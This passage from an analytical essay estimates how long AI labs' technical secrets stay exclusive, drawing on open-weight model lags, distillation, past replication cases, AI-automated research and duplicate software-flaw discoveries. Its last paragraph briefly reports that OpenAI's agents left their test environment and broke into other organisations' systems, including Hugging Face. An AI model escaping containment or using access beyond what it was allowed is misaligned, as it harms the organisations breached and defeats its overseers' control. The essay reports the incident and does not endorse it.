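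The two newest figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject. They don't show that the lag is growing, because they measure narrower skills than the general index. AISI and Epoch AI also use different hacking tests.

How far Chinese models appear to trail American ones can depend heavily on the test. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But The Decoder reports that when the British and American governments' AI institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on hacking, it was far behind the best American models.

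Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Closed companies also don't always release their best models, so the real frontier may be further ahead than the public one.

### Why the lag is not a shelf life

A rival that learns a technique can still need months to train a model that uses it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. It would also have much less hardware than the leader. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as its Chinese competitors MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

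Distillation lets a company copy some of a model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained Kimi K3 on such data, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make a tenfold disadvantage in compute several times smaller but probably can't eliminate it, and describes the evidence as patchy.

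Copying works less well for long tasks. A model that imitates another learns what to do in situations its teacher reached, but its own mistakes take it into situations the teacher never showed it. If it departs from the teacher's path with probability ε at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)<sup>T</sup>

If ε is 1%, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% in a 10-step task and 87% in a 200-step task. Not every departure ruins the task, and reinforcement learning can teach a model to recover. Still, the higher chance of a departure in longer tasks may help explain why GLM-5.2 was further behind on AISI's long simulated attack than on its short tasks.

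A rough calculation shows that the lag is weak evidence of how much secrets matter. Suppose that better algorithms and bigger budgets each add half an order of magnitude a year, so that the leader's effective compute grows tenfold. A rival with the same techniques and a tenth of the leader's compute would be 12 months behind. If distilling the leader's outputs made up for a factor of four, the rival would still be at a 2.5-fold disadvantage, or about five months behind. That is within the measured range, even though the leader has no secrets. If the rival instead had equal compute and no access to the leader's outputs, secrets could account for the whole five months.

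Gaps measured in points are even harder to interpret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that on any test with a maximum score, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose budget grows exponentially, because better hardware and algorithms bring both close to the maximum. On a measure without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap may never close. Improving from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to a test score but cuts errors by a factor of ten. A lag in months is more dependable, because a model reaches a given level on the same date on either scale.

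### GPT-2 and Chinchilla

Two older cases help separate the time needed to copy a model from the time needed to discover a technique. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce misleading text. In August two young computer scientists from Brown University released a model of the same size they had trained themselves. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November.

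OpenAI had published a paper explaining GPT-2's design, so outsiders largely knew the method and still took six months, until August, to reproduce the model. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Today's open-weight developers have far more money and staff than these teams, but their models are also much more expensive. A lag of four to seven months is therefore about what one might see even if the leading companies published their methods.

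DeepMind's correction of OpenAI's advice on scaling, based on its Chinchilla model, was a secret about technique until DeepMind published it in 2022. Shlegeris writes that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew of the correction before then. If he is right, DeepMind had the result to itself for less time than the publication date suggests, and other companies had an advantage over the public that no outsider could see at the time.

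He doesn't say when or how they learned it. They could have run their own experiments, heard a rumour from DeepMind, or brought the knowledge with them when they changed employers, as Anthropic's founders had when they left OpenAI. So the correction could have stayed secret for at most the 26 months between OpenAI's advice and DeepMind's paper, and possibly for much less.

### How long a technique stays exclusive

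A valuable technique at a leading AI company can probably stay secret for about four months to a little over a year. The lower figure comes from the 130 days between o1-preview and the first models that fully rivaled it, and the upper one from the 14 months between the first press reports of OpenAI's work and those rivals. A technique that people can test on small models may stay secret for only weeks. One that requires hundreds of expensive training runs might stay secret for up to two years, as the Chinchilla result could have if it had not been published.

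This range is a judgement based mainly on one well-dated case, and it can't account for rivals who matched a technique without disclosing it or for techniques that are still secret. The open-weight lags are consistent with the range but add little support, since differences in compute and distillation could produce the same lags. Mertens and colleagues found company advantages that lasted throughout the period their data covered, but they couldn't tell how much of those advantages came from secrets.

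The evidence so far doesn't suggest that one secret technique can keep a company years ahead. But a company that keeps finding new techniques could hold a lasting lead even if each one stays exclusive for only a few months. Its lead would depend on how fast it makes discoveries as well as how well it guards them.

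## What AI-automated research does to the life of a secret

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do research. An AI agent, a language model that plans and carries out a task in many steps, can write code, run experiments and look for proofs with little supervision. Rivals with such agents may rediscover a company's secrets sooner. But the company's own agents may take it further ahead while each secret lasts. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether the rivals' agents are as good as the company's.

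### Why secrets might end sooner

The argument for shorter lives rests on three premises, which can be restated in terms of the waiting-time formula, 1/(Nr + q):

- AI adds searchers. People without specialist training can hand a problem to an agent, so N rises.
- AI speeds up each searcher, so r rises.
- People who give the same model the same problem tend to get the same idea, so their searches are no longer independent.

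If AI agents doubled the number of searchers and tripled the speed of each, the rediscovery rate would rise sixfold. Without leaks, an expected wait of 12 months for rediscovery would fall to two.

If a public model gives all its users the same ideas, it would expose secrets that a company found with it, but not those that only the company's staff or a private model could find. Suppose a public model can find a tenth of the ideas in some field. If its successes are random, a second user has a 10% chance of finding whatever the first user found. If it always finds the same tenth, the second user is certain to find any idea the first user got from the model, but the model will never give them one outside that tenth.

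### Why a leader might pull away

The opposing argument is that AI-automated research could help companies keep secrets longer. A company with a better unreleased model and more computing power can speed up its own research without helping its rivals. It can publish less, which gives them less to build on, and employ fewer people who know its secrets. By Quist's rough estimate, cutting the number of insiders from 10,000 to 1,000 would reduce the chance of a betrayal from about 10% to 1%.

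Both arguments can be right, because a secret can last for less time and still give its holder a larger lead. Suppose that rivals need 4 months at today's pace to rediscover a technique, and measure the holder's progress in months of work at today's pace. Then

time the secret lasts = 4 months / rivals' speed

progress covered = time the secret lasts × holder's speed

| Holder's speed | Rivals' speed | Time the secret lasts | Progress the holder makes meanwhile |
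|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 4 months' worth |
| 3 | 3 | About 6 weeks | 4 months' worth |
| 3 | 2 | 2 months | 6 months' worth |
| 3 | 1 | 4 months | 12 months' worth |
| 1 | 3 | About 6 weeks | 6 weeks' worth |

If everyone's research runs three times faster, a secret that would have lasted 4 months lasts about 6 weeks, but its holder gets just as far ahead as before. If only the holder speeds up, the secret still lasts 4 months, and in that time the holder makes what used to be a year's progress. Shorter-lived secrets therefore do not necessarily mean that secrecy has become less valuable.

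AI probably won't speed up every part of research equally. If rivals need 4 months to discover a secret independently, and 2 of those months go on training runs that AI can't shorten, tripling the speed of everything else reduces the wait to 2.7 months rather than 1.3. Leaks through people may not speed up at all, since employees take just as long to change jobs. Leaks would then end a smaller share of secrets, because rivals would more often discover them first.

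### More searchers

Software flaws provide the best data on whether AI adds searchers. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted the finders credited in the CVE List, a public catalogue of disclosed flaws, for *SoK*, their review of AI's role in finding and fixing flaws. Between January and October 2026, the list credited 10,326 different finders, 2.6 times as many as a year earlier. Finders with no previous credit received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025.

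One would expect this if AI were bringing in newcomers, but the records rarely show what tools people used. Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and fewer than 3% name an AI system. Much of the growth also came from software makers examining their own products. Records that makers issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while records from third parties, such as independent researchers, rose 1.6-fold. The result is the same for a government keeping a flaw secret for spying, because the maker's discovery leads to a fix.

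There is more direct evidence from chip design. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight trials in which one faculty member and seven students gave agents research problems, several of them outside the group's expertise. Some of the students had never published a paper. In one trial, agents found a new way to connect points on a chip that kept both the total wire length and the individual paths short. They reached the main idea in 4.8 hours without being told what approach to take. In another, they found that an existing design tool needed only 31 of its 40 operations.

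The agents were less successful at improving a complete, mature tool. A program for placing components on a chip missed its target of a 5% improvement, although several of its parts worked. The trials support the claim that more people can now join a search, but they don't show that everyone who joins can finish it. Zhu and colleagues also examined 8,420 papers from the field's main conferences and journals and found no clear sign that agents had changed who publishes or how much. Most of that research was finished before the 2026 agents existed, so the papers can't yet show those agents' effect.

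### The same model and the same idea

In 2026 two teams used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to prove the same result in quantum cryptography and submitted their papers 3 hours and 18 minutes apart (Scientific American, *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*). The result concerns unclonable encryption, which is meant to stop anyone from splitting an encrypted message into two copies that can both be read with the key.

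Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, let the model work for two hours at a time and redirected it when necessary. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, at two campuses of the University of California, used a custom system that helps models propose and criticise solutions. Both papers credited the model with the core ideas.

The teams worked separately but used the same model, and Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question at a research institute in Berkeley earlier that month. Just before posting the paper, Ananth realised that he had seen the model's first construction before. Anne Broadbent and several collaborators had published essentially the same one earlier in the year, and the new contribution was a proof that it was more secure than anyone had shown.

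This case is better evidence that AI speeds up research than that it leads people to the same idea. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier, and this time he needed about two weeks. But nobody knows how many other people gave the model similar problems and got nothing, or something different. Neither paper had been peer reviewed when the magazine reported on them.

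#### Duplicate reports of software flaws

People who maintain widely used software see such coincidences much more often. Someone who finds a flaw usually gives the maintainers a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix it before making it public. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a mailing-list discussion from spring 2026, Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws within that period. Greg KH (2026), a developer of the Linux kernel (the operating system's core), said that duplicates were arriving within a few days. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws were reported more than once.

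In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" and blamed people running the same AI tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware. According to the kernel's new documentation, several researchers find the same flaws, "often on the same day" (quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*). Maintainers now generally treat flaws found with AI as public from the start, because they think secrecy achieves little when several people can find a flaw with common tools (Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026)).

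Bagnall's figure of a third isn't directly comparable with the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found before AI tools were common, because it is an impression from one project and covers no stated period. A project that receives many more reports will also get more duplicates, even if the senders use different tools.

#### Shared tools or easy flaws

The duplicates could come from shared tools or from flaws that any competent tool would find. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the second explanation in *HoF-Bench*. They work for AISLE, a security company whose AI system had found the 95 flaws in the test. They gave ten cheap models the files that contained each flaw and ran each model four times. When the models first wrote themselves a short briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. The same flaws therefore tend to be easy or hard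 for different models to find.

In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw, it missed that flaw in at least one of its four identical attempts. One attempt by each of the four leading models together found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four attempts by the best model. The gain from using different models was small, partly because the best model was stronger than the other three.

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by the security company Snyk, each model scanned the same code five times. Of the known flaws that a model found at all, 85% turned up in every scan, but only 14% of its additional reports did. The known flaws were probably easy to find, since Snyk's own scanner had already detected them, and some of the additional reports may have been mistakes. A rival with the same model is thus likely to find the obvious results quickly but may need many attempts to find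 the others, though a company with enough computing power can make those attempts.

### With hints and without

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested whether agents could reproduce known improvements in AI training. They used a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on the same hardware. In under a year, the contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to less than 3. For each of 19 improvements, the agent received the previous record-holder's code and tried to make it faster. The score was

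share of speed-up recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If a person had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9, it would score 50%.

Some agents got no hints, which made the task similar to independent rediscovery. Others got a description of the improvement, as a rival would after a leak.

| What the agent received | Average share of the speed-up recovered |
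|---|---|
| No hint | Under 20% for every agent |
| An outline of the new code | About 40% for the best model |
| The outline, a description in words and a short paper | 46% for the best combination of model and search method |

The description more than doubled the best agents' score, but even with it they recovered less than half of the improvement. But DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single kind of hint than with none, apparently because it tried complicated changes and broke the code. Agents also had trouble building on their own work. The best one recovered about 60% of the first improvement and 20% of the second, but none of the third.

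These scores may overstate the agents' ability to rediscover techniques, because some of the solutions were probably online before the models' training ended. The experiment shows that leading agents in early 2025 were poor at rediscovering training techniques, but agents have improved a great deal since then, so the result gives little reason to expect agents in late 2026 to be equally poor.

A small hint can already be enough for AI agents to find a software flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer who used agents to find a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before the public fix was available. A published fix reveals even more, and Lbath and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could turn fixes for web browsers into working attacks within hours. This is why Bagnall still sees a case for releasing fixes simultaneously, even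 if the flaws are no longer worth keeping secret.

Public records don't yet show attackers moving faster. Among flaws attacked within 90 days of disclosure, the median time from disclosure until the US government listed an attack was 2 to 5 days each year from 2022 to 2026. Lbath and colleagues suggest that attackers may not yet use AI at scale, or that they use it in ways the catalogues don't record.

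The AISLE test also specified which files its models should examine, usually about 900 lines of code. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws with this help, but a rival without it would first have to find the right files in a whole program. The result therefore shows how well cheap models can complete a discovery after a partial leak, and the 68% success rate isn't a rate of independent rediscovery.

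### How much research AI already does

AI companies' own measures suggest that automation is advancing quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These ratings were made by the company's own models, so outsiders have reason to be cautious.

The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, but the 26% is not evidence of a threefold speed-up.

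OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined tasks and complete ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less clearly defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but the agents could not have seen the papers during training, which is an advantage over the speedrunning test.

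This evidence supports the premise that AI speeds up each searcher, but helps more with building and testing an idea than with choosing a good one. If that is right, AI will help a rival most after a leak or an existence proof, when the rival already knows what to try. DeepSeek and Moonshot were in that position after OpenAI released o1-preview. A secret that nobody has hinted at would be safer, at least until agents get better at deciding which questions to pursue.

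The chip-design trials suggest that the idea is often the quick part of research. In three of the longer projects, the researchers reached an early milestone, such as choosing a direction or completing a first study, within a week. After that came 84–87% of the project's time, much of it spent on implementation and comparison with stronger alternatives. The agents did most of this work, and the supervising researcher estimated that he spent only a few hours a week on it. It still took weeks, which would delay a rival that already had the idea.

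### What a private model adds

Anthropic's Mythos is the clearest test of the argument that a better private model protects its owner's discoveries. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws and restricted the model to selected partners. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether models without this restriction could find six flaws linked to Mythos. Each model received the file containing the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Moonshot's Kimi K2 found none.

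These misses are consistent with the claim that a private model can find things users of other models won't soon rediscover. But six flaws are a small sample, and Anthropic may have searched for much longer than the researchers who tried to repeat its results. The paper cautions that the public evidence doesn't separate the effect of the model's ability from that of the size of the search. The AISLE test is evidence against the claim, since much cheaper models recovered most of the flaws in it, although those flaws were not first found by a restricted model like Mythos.

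The private lead was also short. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out four months after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

Even a short lead in tools could be valuable. Suppose that a company's private model triples its research speed and that rivals get an equally good model 4 months later. Rivals work at today's pace until then and three times as fast afterwards. For a technique that takes W months to rediscover at today's pace, where W is at least 4,

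time the secret lasts = 4 + (W − 4)/3 months

The holder works at triple speed throughout, so it makes W + 8 months' worth of progress. Without the private lead, it would have made W months' worth. A technique that takes a year to rediscover at today's pace would last 6.7 months and give the holder 20 months' worth of progress instead of 12. The tripled speed is an assumption, and the 4 months come from hacking, where rivals may catch up faster or more slowly than in AI research. The holder could repeat the gain by training a better private model each time rivals caught up.

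There is little evidence yet for the other parts of the opposing argument. Automation could let a company confine a secret to fewer people, since the chip-design trials took only a few hours of supervision a week. But agents could also create new ways for secrets to get out. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of several organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. If someone used agents that capable to steal a rival's research, the security of the computers holding a secret would matter more than the number of employees who know it.
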